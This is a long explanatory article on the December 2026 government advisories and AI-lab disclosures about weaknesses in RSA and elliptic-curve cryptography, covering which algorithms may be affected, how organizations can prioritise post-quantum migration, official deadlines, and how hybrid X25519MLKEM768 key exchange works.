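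NIST's statement, also from 3 December, was less helpful than it looked. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that when NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, it seemed to be addressing the published lattice work and not the private disclosures. NIST also said that it was reviewing whether its older standards were still adequate and would soon publish a faster timetable for withdrawing them. But it called them only "quantum-vulnerable", a term that covers both RSA and elliptic curves.

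On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose. They also said they would finish their own migration, previously several years away, by the middle of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they restricted access to the findings.

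The companies also said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". This is mostly useful to engineers as a guide to the kind of repair to expect. A programmer can patch a mistake in one piece of software without changing the algorithm, but if the mathematics is weaker than people thought, every correct implementation has the same problem and needs a larger key or a different algorithm.

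Somebody else may have found the weaknesses first. Soghoian points out that the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and that only people with access to classified information can say whether it already knew. Anthropic and OpenAI warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". None of this is evidence that anyone has used such an attack, but an organization can't tell from the date of the announcement when its traffic first became readable, if it ever did.

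### Why these are not the lattice results

Readers could easily have confused this news with the lattice papers, because Anthropic was involved in both, both concerned AI and encryption, and they came out in the same week. In *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems*, Shao (2026) asked readers "Confused?" after describing Monday's papers and Wednesday's two government statements.

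| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30 November, with proofs | 2 December, without details |
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Affect | The mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some cryptography now in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Quantum computer needed? | Yes, an impossibly large one | Not disclosed |
| Cost of an attack | Far more than 2^1000 operations | Not disclosed |

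The companies stated on 5 December that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, which settled whether the lattice work had prompted the government's warning. Hurst had left that question open on 2 December, which was reasonable at the time. The NSA's advice had already suggested the same answer. It would rush classified systems onto ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the general-purpose public-key schemes in CNSA 2.0, which lists the algorithms the NSA requires for national security systems. That would be a very strange response to a weakness in those two schemes.

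Confusing the two could lead an organization to do the wrong thing. Someone who hears that AI has found a flaw in encryption, and assumes it is the flaw in lattices, might decide to stay on elliptic curves until things calm down. But the government was warning about schemes in the other group, the ones that the migration is meant to replace. The companies said that the new standards don't share these particular weaknesses, but the standards could still have others.

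### Which algorithms the discoveries affect

Post-quantum schemes replace RSA, elliptic curves and the older finite-field Diffie–Hellman, but not AES. If moving to these schemes deals with the weaknesses, as the government and the companies say, then the weaknesses are presumably in something the schemes replace. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, also thinks this likely.

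The argument since then has been about RSA and the smaller elliptic curves. P-256 and Curve25519 both use numbers of about 256 bits, and most secure web connections depend on one or the other. Curve25519 is called X25519 when used for key exchange and Ed25519 when used for signatures. P-384 is a larger curve that takes more computing time and should be much harder to attack.

Within hours of the NSA's advisory, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA hadn't said so, and his argument, in a post that he called hastily drafted, is about what the agency included and what it left out:

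- The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which takes in P-256 without naming it.
- It also told them to look for EdDSA, the family of signatures that includes Ed25519, and for pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about the same strength.
- It didn't put RSA on that list.
- Where operators can't yet use post-quantum signatures for their most trusted keys, it pointed them to P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA, and allowed 2,048-bit RSA for some old equipment.

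Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A new quantum algorithm wouldn't be a significant threat without a quantum computer to run it on, and the NSA announced no progress in building one.

Hurst, who has worked on such migrations, says he trusts Valsorda's judgment but is less sure of this conclusion. The NSA had already chosen P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits in older guidance, so Hurst would expect the new advisory to include them whether or not anyone had discovered an attack.

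Hurst has the stronger argument about the list itself. In the passage that Valsorda quotes, the NSA asks operators to look for algorithms that neither CNSA 2.0 nor its predecessor, CNSA 1.0, approves, and then gives examples. P-256 has been off the NSA's list since 2015. An official who knew nothing about any discovery and simply copied out what the old lists exclude would have written something very similar.

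The same objection weakens the reassuring half of Valsorda's reading. Large RSA keys were on the old list, so the NSA had no need to flag them, and their absence from the new warning is poor evidence that RSA is unharmed. The allowance for 2,048-bit RSA is slightly better evidence. NIST rates those keys somewhat weaker than P-256, and it would be odd to tolerate them if the discoveries had badly damaged RSA. But the NSA may have allowed them only because some old equipment can't use anything else.

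According to Valsorda, the NSA told operators who need a hybrid to follow a specification that includes the common combination of X25519 and ML-KEM-768, contrary to all its previous recommendations. This fits less easily with routine guidance. He takes it as a sign that the agency wants people to use whatever is most widely available. That seems right, but it is evidence of a hurry and doesn't help identify the algorithm that caused it.

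Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, described the clues as "a few tea leaves" in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). He first concluded that some elliptic curves are no longer strong enough while others are still fine. Since RSA remained acceptable, he also suggested that AI systems had made no progress on factoring, or perhaps had even proved that factoring is hard. Bellovin built on Valsorda's analysis, which he called the best he had seen, so his view shouldn't count as independent support for it, and Hurst's objection applies to both.

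Prince gave the broadest answer when asked which systems could be at risk, telling people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". His answer deserves attention because he had inside knowledge, while Valsorda, Hurst and Bellovin were working from public documents. Still, "assume" is advice about planning. Post-quantum schemes replace both RSA and elliptic curves, so someone who had promised not to reveal the affected algorithm could honestly give the same advice whichever one it was. His remark is therefore only weak evidence that someone has broken RSA, though it is a good reason not to treat RSA as a safe alternative.

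The security writer Bruce Schneier was at first surprised by the NSA's announcement (Schneier 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Soghoian reports that Schneier later added a note to the post saying that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though cryptographers use that word differently from most people. If the source had seen the findings, this rumor is the best public evidence for Valsorda's conclusion. But Valsorda's post was already circulating by then, and the anonymous source could have been repeating it.

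256-bit curves seem the most likely candidate, mostly because of Schneier's source and less because of the advisory's wording. Nobody with official knowledge has confirmed this publicly, and nobody has ruled out RSA. The dispute matters little to an organization that can move to post-quantum schemes, since it will replace both RSA and the curves. It matters more to an organization that needs a stopgap, because P-384 or a large RSA key would help if Valsorda is right but might not if the problem is wider.

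### Why hurry if the threat isn't immediate

Schneier's caution about the word "broken" explains part of the apparent contradiction. The best published attack on P-256 using ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found a substantially faster method, even if it were still impractical to run. The table shows how long an attack would take on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second. Only the first row describes a known attack. The other two are hypothetical and are not estimates of what the companies found.

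| Steps needed | Time on that machine |
|---|---|
| 2^128 | 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | 2 weeks |

If an attack took 2^100 steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but everyone's bank account would still be safe. It would also be time to stop using the curve, because the next improvement might make the attack another 2^20 times faster. An official who knew of such a result could say both "immediately" and "no immediate threat" without contradiction. At 2^80 steps, a rich government could attack a few chosen targets, but criminals couldn't attack everyone. Valsorda suggests that the phrase "immediate and widespread" leaves room for roughly that situation, in which the attack is barely practical and few organizations can afford it.

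The later statements make that less likely without ruling it out. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat, apparently without qualifying how widespread it was. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", which is slightly narrower because the public doesn't include, for example, a foreign ministry. They may all have chosen their words carefully, or they may have written in a hurry. Without an estimate of the resources the attack requires, it is hard to infer much more from the wording.

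The two government statements also had different readers. Valsorda thinks the joint statement was meant for the general public, while the NSA's advice was for people who look after military and intelligence secrets. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) likewise describes the technical guidance as primarily for the systems that hold those secrets and for their contractors. Bellovin doesn't much mind if somebody reads his Amazon purchase history in 75 years, but he notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets at least that long, so even an attack that becomes practical only in 2060 would do harm.

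Some of the urgency was unrelated to the discoveries. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, points to a CNSA 2.0 deadline on 1 January, a month away, from which the NSA generally requires new equipment for national security systems to support the new algorithms. President Trump had also signed an order in June to speed up the migration. Hurst thinks the urgency arises simply because AI is getting better at mathematics and the federal government knows how slowly it changes its own systems. In 2008 the government gave agencies until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, which uses signatures to protect the internet's address book. Nearly seventeen years after that deadline, NIST can still find federal domains without it.

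Hurst's explanation accounts for the NSA's tone better than for what came afterwards. By 5 December, a named British official had called the discovery valid, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, had moved their own migrations forward by years. The companies' decision is better evidence than the wording of any statement, because it will cost them money and take up engineers' time. It also fits the official assessment fairly well. They would hardly give themselves until the middle of 2027 if they thought attackers could already read their traffic, and they could have kept their old dates if they thought the weaknesses were a curiosity.

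The 2027 target is a poor guide to how fast anyone else should migrate. Both companies are obvious targets for foreign spies, and both have far more engineers and AI agents for the work than a regional hospital does. The NCSC, which was also briefed, has kept 2031 as the date for the most important work in Britain. It isn't clear whether the NCSC was briefed before or after it restated the timetable, so the date may still change.

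Most people with no stake in the announcement were neither alarmed nor indifferent. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought readers were making too much of the advisories and called the migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency, according to Soghoian. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should adopt the new algorithms quickly anyway. An unnamed US official said more bluntly that "people don't need to hoard food," according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

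For most organizations, the warning is a reason to start migrating sooner and finish faster, but not to shut systems down abruptly. It could change the plan for signatures. The usual advice is to migrate key exchange first, partly because forging a signature is assumed to require a quantum computer. If Valsorda is right that the attack runs on ordinary computers, forgery could become possible much sooner. Once such an attack became affordable, a forger could impersonate a server or sign a malicious software update.

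## Deciding what to move first, and by when

An organization that decides to start sooner may use RSA and elliptic curves in hundreds of places, and its engineers can't change them all in a month, so it has to choose which to change first. The most concrete official guide is the NSA's technical advisory of 2 December, "Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum". The agency wrote it for national security systems, but most of the actions it lists would also suit a bank or a hospital.

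### The NSA's list of actions

The NSA's press release summarizes the work in three stages: inventory the cryptography, assess the risk, then triage and implement. The advisory breaks this into six steps, according to *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), a commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a mid-sized organization and don't come from the NSA.

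| Step | What operators do | Speed | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inventory their cryptography | Weeks for a first version | Suppliers who don't answer |
| 2 | Configure TLS to drop weaker options | Days, on up-to-date software | Old software at either end |
| 3 | Set up new certificate authorities | Months | Products that can't yet handle ML-DSA |
| 4 | Reissue certificates and re-sign software | Months | Step 3 |
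| 5 | Update firmware | Months or years | Manufacturers |
| 6 | Triage whatever they can't fix, and monitor it closely | Continuous | Gaps in the inventory |

Step 2, moving to TLS 1.3, is the quickest real improvement on the list. TLS is the protocol behind the browser's padlock, and the NSA wants operators to use version 1.3, which dates from 2018. According to *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* (2026), this upgrade "often delivers immediate risk reduction". Much of the remaining work also depends on it. The standard ways of using ML-KEM in TLS work only with version 1.3, so changing the settings on a 1.2 server won't give it post-quantum key exchange.

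The later steps are slower, partly because they have to happen in order. Nobody can issue the new certificates in step 4 until step 3 has set up the new certificate authorities, which are the organizations or departments that sign certificates. The R Street Institute finds it strange that a press release demanding "immediate" action came with a list that will take months or years to complete. It suggests reading the word as an order to "immediately begin" by finding the money, calling suppliers and starting the inventory. Trying to "immediately finish" would mean putting new algorithms on equipment that can't handle them, which would cause outages.

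That reading must be right, because some of the work can't be finished yet at any price. Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) targets early February 2027 for general availability of ML-DSA website certificates, and even that depends on the browsers. Federal buyers also have few products to choose from. The R Street Institute points out that by September only 16 post-quantum implementations had passed FIPS 140-3, the US government's certification for cryptographic products.

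In the same press release, the NSA also tells operators to write the new algorithms into contracts and to buy equipment with enough memory and processing power for later ones. This may be the cheapest step. A building controller bought next month that supports only elliptic-curve cryptography could still be running in 2040, so changing the purchase requirements now at least stops the inventory from growing.

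### What goes into an inventory

A cryptographic inventory lists where an organization uses cryptography and what kind. The NSA tells operators to record the algorithms each system uses for key exchange, signatures and certificates, and how its devices check their firmware, the software built into them. That is enough to identify the vulnerable systems, but deciding which to fix first also requires knowing how long the data must stay secret, who is responsible for the system and whether anyone can update it.

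Suppose a hospital group copies patient records to a backup site, takes card payments in its pharmacies, and is secretly negotiating to buy a rival. Its inventory might include these three entries:

| | Patient records | Card payments | Merger file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | VPN, an encrypted tunnel between two sites | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 |
| Key exchange | 3,072-bit Diffie–Hellman | P-256 | P-384 |
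| Certificate | RSA-2048 | P-256 | RSA-2048 |
| Product or library | Firmware in the VPN devices | OpenSSL in the card terminals | A supplier's file-sharing service |
| Owner | Network team | Finance | Legal department |
| Data must stay secret for | 25 years | A few days | 10 years |
| Can someone update it? | Yes, once the manufacturer releases new firmware | Only by replacing the terminals | Only the supplier |

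Engineers can collect the top half of that table mostly with scanners, which connect to each server and record the protocols and algorithms it accepts. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* covers free scanners for TLS and SSH. Recent versions of OpenSSH also warn users when a connection isn't safe against quantum computers, and administrators can use those warnings as part of the inventory.

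Scanners can't examine the inside of a product, and they miss anything that is switched off or behind a firewall when they run. For software, engineers can search the code for cryptographic libraries, the ready-made components that do the arithmetic. For bought products, they can ask the supplier for a cryptography bill of materials, which lists the algorithms, keys and certificates inside. Some facts are known only to staff, for example that a file on the legal department's shared drive has to stay secret until 2036.

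An inventory can easily become a reason to put off everything else. The hospital group can turn on post-quantum key exchange for its website before it has found every door lock and infusion pump, and it can start the risk assessment with a list of the twenty systems that carry its most sensitive data. US agencies have less excuse for starting an inventory only now. The R Street Institute notes that an agency that needed this advisory to begin one must have ignored both a presidential order and a White House directive.

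### Harvest now, decrypt later

The threat that determines what to move first is "harvest now, decrypt later", in which attackers record encrypted traffic now to decrypt it later. In August 2023, three US agencies jointly warned in the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* that attackers "could" target sensitive information this way. In this month's press release, the NSA wrote that adversaries "are already collecting" it.

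The NSA gave no examples, and copying traffic leaves little trace, so outsiders can't check how often this happens. It is very plausible that embassies and arms manufacturers are targets. Nobody can store everything, so spies will probably skip most low-value data, such as pharmacy receipts. An organization should consider who would want its data in ten years as well as how long the data stays sensitive.

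Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test for whether a migration will finish in time. It uses three numbers:

- x, the years the data must stay secret
- y, the years the migration will take
- z, the years until someone can break the old scheme

An organization's data is at risk if x + y is greater than z, the number of years until an attack on the old scheme arrives. The last data sent under that scheme will leave y years from now and must stay secret for another x years. If the attack arrives before those x years are over, an eavesdropper who kept a copy can read the data while it still needs to be secret.

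Data sent today is at risk only if x alone is greater than z, so the common summary of the rule, "your data is already exposed", is not always true. The merger file, with x = 10 and y = 1, fails the test if the attack is ten and a half years away, because the sum is 11. But a document sent today will be harmless by the time anyone can read it. Only documents sent in the last six months of the migration are at risk, and the hospital group could avoid that risk by finishing in half the time.

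The next table applies the rule to all three systems, with three guesses for when the attack will arrive. The migration times are invented too.

| | x | y | x + y | Attack in 12 years | Attack in 5 years | Attack in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 25 | 3 | 28 | 16 years over | 23 years over | 26 years over |
| Merger file | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 year to spare | 6 years over | 9 years over |
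| Card payments | About 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 years to spare | 2 years to spare | 1 year over |

With 12 years to go, the patient records come first. The legal department can wait until December 2027 to start moving the merger file, and finance could leave the card terminals until 2035. The near-zero x for payments assumes that each payment carries a code that soon becomes useless. If the terminals send real card numbers, which stay valid for years, x is several years and finance has less time.

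The patient records are 16 years over, and no migration can protect the copies that eavesdroppers already have. That system should still move first, because each day of delay exposes more data, which may not be true of the other two.

### If the attack comes sooner

Estimates of z, the time until quantum computers can break current encryption, have been falling. AFCEA's *The Real Threat of Quantum to Cryptography* (2026) reports that specialists at a US intelligence conference in August expected such computers sooner than people had thought. The R Street Institute points to more efficient quantum computer designs, including one that the Sydney startup Iceberg Quantum introduced in February.

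An earlier attack date takes the same number of years off every row of the table, so the order of the rows stays the same, but more systems are at risk at once. If the attack is five years away, the hospital group can no longer leave the merger file until next year, because every document it sends is already at risk. If the attack is two years away, all three systems fail.

The order of work can then change because the harms differ, and Mosca's rule measures lateness without accounting for how many people a leak would hurt. For the last year of the terminal migration, an attacker could read card payments as they happened, while the codes still worked. The group might well decide that protecting thousands of customers matters more than protecting one deal, even though the merger file is nine years over and the payments are only one year over.

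The order can also change if the old schemes don't all fail together. Suppose the undisclosed discoveries lead to an affordable attack on 256-bit curves in two years, while everything else lasts for 12. The card payments use P-256, so they would be one year over. The merger file uses P-384 and would still have a year to spare, so the payments would move ahead of it. This is a good reason to record the exact curve in the inventory, not just "elliptic curve".

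Nobody knows z, and a single guess makes the answer look far more certain than it is. Most boards would find a probability more useful than "one year to spare". In the Global Risk Institute's survey, the average odds of a code-breaking machine within ten years were 28% to 49%, which is very roughly the chance that a merger document recorded today will become readable while it still matters.

For signatures, the rule leaves out x because forgery doesn't expose old traffic. The organization only has to finish migrating before the attack arrives. If nobody can change a device's firmware check, the migration isn't finished until the device is scrapped.

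### An order of work

Some measures cost so little that they don't need a ranking. The rest depends on the risk assessment. With the longest of the three attack dates, the hospital group could reasonably work in this order:

1. This month, turn on hybrid key exchange wherever up-to-date software already supports it, and change the requirements for new purchases.
2. Start on the patient records. While waiting for the manufacturer's firmware, run the old VPN inside a second tunnel that uses ML-KEM.
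3. Ask the file-sharing supplier for a date. If it won't give one, use a different service for the next deal.
4. Order post-quantum card terminals when the current ones are due for replacement, or earlier if the attack date moves.
5. Decide what to do about equipment that nobody can update.

If engineers can set up the second tunnel in three months, y for the patient records falls from three years to a quarter of a year, and the group avoids adding almost three years of records to an eavesdropper's collection. The group still has to replace the VPN devices eventually, but with much less at stake.

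This order roughly follows Valsorda, who tells organizations without post-quantum key exchange to start there. He also thinks signatures have gone "from a later thing to a now thing", so the group should be preparing new certificates at the same time. He adds, in passing, that flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer might still matter more than cryptography. A hospital with an unpatched server can lose all its patient records this week to a criminal who doesn't need to break any cryptography, so it shouldn't take people off patching the server to work on the VPN.

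The fifth item can involve a trade-off. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, looks at TPMs, the security chips that many computers use to store the key that proves their identity. Most chips more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. RSA-2048 might be safer than P-256 at the moment, but it signs much more slowly, which causes trouble if the chip has to sign every connection. The owner could instead keep a stronger key on the computer's disk, but a thief could copy it much more easily there.

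Garrett, who stresses that he is not a cryptographer, guesses that extracting a key from such a chip costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a thief would attack the chip anyway, so its owner loses nothing by leaving the weak key in place, but the owner should reconsider if it costs less. Triage of old equipment therefore depends on the cost of breaking P-256, which Garrett doesn't know and the government and the companies are withholding.

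### The deadlines and whom they bind

Several official timetables now exist, and people often quote them as if they applied to everyone.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's own timetable. NIST published this report, known as IR 8547, on 27 October. It is the final version of the draft behind the US dates that Membrey cited, and it keeps both dates. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, meaning agencies may still use them but have to accept the risk, and will disallow them after 2035. AES isn't affected. Regenscheid (2026), presenting the draft in March, listed symmetric encryption with at least 128 bits of security as still approved.

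According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST's final version deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 at every approved key size. The draft applied that date only to weaker keys such as RSA-2048. An agency that moves from P-256 to P-384 this winter as a stopgap will therefore have about four years before P-384 is deprecated.

The most sensitive federal systems have earlier deadlines, which EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives as 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures. These dates come from the order that President Trump signed in June. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), which tells agencies how to carry out the order, requires them to remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by 31 December 2030, wording that probably leaves room for an agency running late to do less.

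| Timetable | Date | What should happen | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNSA 2.0 | 1 January 2027 | New purchases use post-quantum algorithms | Owners of US national security systems, and through them their suppliers |
| Chrome's P-256 rule | 15 March 2027 | Chrome stops trusting website certificates from authorities with P-256 keys | Public certificate authorities, and websites that use them |
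| US presidential order | End of 2030 and end of 2031 | Agencies finish moving key exchange, then signatures | Federal agencies, for their most sensitive systems |
| NIST IR 8547 | After 2030 and after 2035 | NIST deprecates the old schemes, then disallows them | Federal agencies |
| British guidance | 2028, start of 2031 and 2035 | Organizations finish their inventory and plan, then the most important systems, then the rest | Nobody directly, because it is advice |
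| EU roadmap | End of 2026, end of 2030 and end of 2035 | Countries start, then finish high-risk uses, then medium-risk ones | Nobody directly, because it is a recommendation to member states |

A private hospital in Ohio or Lyon therefore doesn't have to meet any date in that table by law, unless a regulator or a customer adopts one. NIST (2026) says its timelines are for federal agencies and are a resource for everyone else. But manufacturers that sell to the US government would rather make one version of a product than two, so the hospital will probably find post-quantum equipment easier to buy from 2027.

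Chrome's deadline is the closest one for ordinary websites, and the only one with an automatic penalty. From 15 March, visitors to an affected site will see a full-page warning. Hurst (2026) found in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired web certificates were issued under an authority with a P-256 key. Nearly all of them will expire before the deadline, and their replacements will come from authorities with P-384 or RSA keys. Most site owners therefore only need to check that their provider will replace the certificate in time. The rule doesn't depend on the key in the site's own certificate, and it doesn't apply to private authorities that a company has added to Chrome.

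Chrome's rule won't make any site post-quantum, because Shor's algorithm breaks both P-384 and RSA. A company could spend the winter replacing certificates, meet the only deadline with a visible penalty, and still leave its patient records as exposed as before.

The official dates are deadlines, and nobody calculated them for a particular organization's data. The hospital group could wait until the end of 2030 to protect its patient records and still meet the US, British and EU schedules, but eavesdroppers could collect four more years of records in the meantime. For its card payments, the official date is the earlier one. If the attack is 12 years away, Mosca's rule would let finance start in 2035, but NIST's timetable would require a federal agency to finish by then. An organization should work to the official date or the one from Mosca's rule, whichever is earlier, and should expect NIST's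 date to move up, since NIST has promised a faster timetable.

### Where plans go wrong

An organization can meet every deadline and still leave data exposed if its inventory is incomplete. The usual gaps are equipment that people don't think of as computers and services run by someone else. Otto reported that Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, advised organizations to make sure they understand their cloud provider's plans. This is sound advice because a hospital, for example, may have moved most of its data to a provider and never asked which algorithm the provider uses.

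Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, found P-256 outside the web in places that few inventories would include. It protects 16 of the 19 root certificates behind US caller ID, which phone companies use to vouch for a caller's number, and 21 of the 24 unexpired roots behind mobile driver's licences. Software trusts a root certificate without checking it against any other, so a forger who broke its key could sign fake certificates that the software would accept.

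Caller ID also shows why finding a weak algorithm may not be enough to replace it. The technical standard requires every phone company to support one signature method, which uses P-256. If one company started signing calls with P-384, the others couldn't check its signatures until they updated their systems. In cases like this, the inventory should record who else has to agree, because y depends on the slowest of them.

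Planned projects can also add new problems after the inventory is complete. IANA, which manages the top level of the internet's domain name system, intends to create its first P-256 key for that system on 30 April 2027, according to Hurst. It made the plan before this week's warning, and would start using P-256 about six weeks after Chrome begins rejecting the curve in certificate authorities. Many companies probably have similar, smaller projects in next year's budget.

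The other common failure is leaving the old scheme switched on. When two computers connect, they choose an option that both support. If the hospital turns on hybrid key exchange but the laboratory it works with doesn't, test results will keep travelling under X25519 alone. Nobody will get an error message, and the hospital's settings page will show that it has post-quantum encryption. Engineers can catch this by logging which key exchange each connection used. Once every partner on a link supports hybrid key exchange, they can turn the old option off.

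Ishikiriyama (2026), in *NSA and NCSC Both Push for Immediate PQC Migration*, goes further and explains how to leave the old algorithms out of the software, so that no connection can fall back to them. The post is for customers of wolfSSL, which sells cryptographic software for small devices. Leaving the old algorithms out is sensible for a closed system whose owner controls both ends, but it also removes hybrids, which still need an elliptic curve. An organization that wants hybrids has to keep the curve and forbid connections that use it alone.

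A public website can't require post-quantum encryption yet. About a quarter of human traffic through Cloudflare still doesn't use it, so a site with similar visitors would lock out roughly that share of them. The site will have to accept the old key exchange for some time, and it shouldn't promise visitors who use it that their data is safe from being recorded now and decrypted later.

With certificates, the remaining exposure is harder to see. A company can create a new root, issue new certificates under it and install it on every laptop, and still be open to forgery. As Hurst points out, an attacker who can forge certificates under the old root can fool every device that still trusts it, even if the device also has the new one. The company isn't protected until it has removed the old root from every device.

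## Combining classical and post-quantum key exchange

An up-to-date browser and server usually agree on a key using X25519MLKEM768, a hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768. Server settings list it as a single option, but the browser and server run two complete key exchanges at once and combine the results into one key.

### How X25519MLKEM768 works

Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, define the combination. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, published their specification as RFC 10024 in August 2026. A connection goes like this:

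1. The browser makes a fresh key pair for each method. It keeps the private keys and sends both public keys, joined end to end.
2. The server checks that the ML-KEM key is well formed. It uses the key to produce a random secret and a ciphertext, which only the browser can turn back into that secret.
3. The server makes its own X25519 key pair and combines its private key with the browser's public key to get another secret.
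4. The server sends the ciphertext and its X25519 public key to the browser, which uses its two private keys to work out the same two secrets.
5. Both computers join the secrets, with ML-KEM's first, and put the result into TLS's key derivation function.

The X25519 part works because the two computers' secret numbers can be applied in either order with the same result. Each computer uses its secret number to compute a public point, which it sends to the other. It then applies the same secret number to the point it receives. Both computers get the same final point, which an eavesdropper who saw only the two public points can't work out.

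| | ML-KEM-768 | X25519 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser sends | 1,184 bytes | 32 bytes | 1,216 bytes |
| Server sends | 1,088 bytes | 32 bytes | 1,120 bytes |
| Secret that both compute and neither sends | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |

Nearly all the traffic comes from the lattice half. In *ML-KEM*, Antipov breaks down the 1,184 bytes of an ML-KEM-768 public key. Three blocks of 256 numbers, at 12 bits per number, take up 1,152 bytes. The other 32 bytes are a seed from which the server regenerates the rest of the public equations. The ciphertext is a little smaller because ML-KEM rounds its numbers.

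The key derivation function, HKDF, hashes the 64 bytes into a value that looks random. TLS derives its encryption keys from that value and a record of the messages so far. Before hybrids, TLS fed the 32-byte X25519 secret into HKDF at the same step, so engineers could add ML-KEM without redesigning the rest of the protocol.

### What the combination guarantees

*Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* (Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron, 2026) describes the general construction that X25519MLKEM768 follows. The resulting key should stay secret as long as at least one of the methods remains unbroken. An eavesdropper who has broken ML-KEM would know the first 32 of the 64 input bytes used to derive the key, but that wouldn't reveal half the key. The remaining 32 bytes have far too many possible values to try, and each value would produce a completely different key.

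A badly designed combination can be weaker than either method used properly on its own. For example, if a programmer builds a 128-bit key by taking 64 bits from each secret, anyone who breaks one method has only 2^64 possibilities left to try, which a well-funded attacker could manage.

Joining the secrets and hashing them avoids that mistake, but the security proof for TLS still depends on several conditions:

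- The hash function has to produce output that looks random even to someone who knows one of the two secrets.
- Each secret must have a fixed length. Otherwise "12" followed by "345" and "123" followed by "45" would give the same input, and the time the hash takes could reveal a secret's length.
- The computers must generate the keys for the two methods independently.
- The post-quantum method must stay secure if software uses a public key more than once, because TLS allows this. ML-KEM meets this condition, but some simpler lattice schemes don't.

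Timing leaks from secrets of varying length have enabled real attacks on TLS, including Raccoon. ML-KEM and X25519 both produce secrets of fixed length.

A predictable random number generator can undermine both key exchanges if they share it. In ML-KEM, the server encrypts a random number and the client recovers it exactly, so the client sees some of the generator's raw output. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that a malicious client might use that output to work out other outputs, including the server's X25519 secret.

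They also warn that the security analysis relies on the way TLS 1.3 records its messages. A company that copies the method into its own VPN or messaging protocol can't assume that the security guarantee still holds.

### How widely people use it

Latacora cites Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) for the most-quoted figure, 73% of the human traffic to Cloudflare's network. The share was just over 65% in April, according to heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*.

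That figure covers only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. When Cloudflare fetches something from the website's own server, it opens another connection, which may use a different key exchange. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) points out that Cloudflare counts the two connections in different units, so the figures can't be combined into one percentage. A hospital whose patients all connect to Cloudflare with ML-KEM could still be sending their records between Cloudflare and its own server with X25519 alone.

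Chrome, Edge and Firefox all offer X25519MLKEM768. Latacora cites a survey of the 10,000 most popular sites in which about 60% of those that responded also accepted it. Visitors barely notice the overhead. Antipov reports that the browser's opening message grew from 300–500 bytes to roughly 1,300–1,500, and that the median handshake in Chrome took 4% longer.

Other widely used software combines the same kinds of mathematics:

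| Software | Combination | In use since |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | X25519 with another lattice scheme at first, then with ML-KEM-768 | 2022, and 2025 for ML-KEM |
| Signal | X25519 with Kyber-1024, the early version of ML-KEM-1024 | 2023 |
| iMessage | P-256 with Kyber | 2024 |

All of these, like the web's usual choice, pair a lattice scheme with a 256-bit curve.

### Testing the advice case by case

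Membrey's rule was not to rely on the new encryption alone. How much a hybrid key exchange helps depends on what fails and on whether the attacker needs a quantum computer.

| What happens | X25519 alone | ML-KEM alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone breaks ML-KEM with ordinary computers | Secret | Readable | Secret |
| Someone breaks X25519 with ordinary computers | Readable | Secret | Secret |
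| A large quantum computer runs Shor's algorithm | Readable | Secret | Secret, thanks only to ML-KEM |
| Both methods fail | Readable | Readable | Readable |

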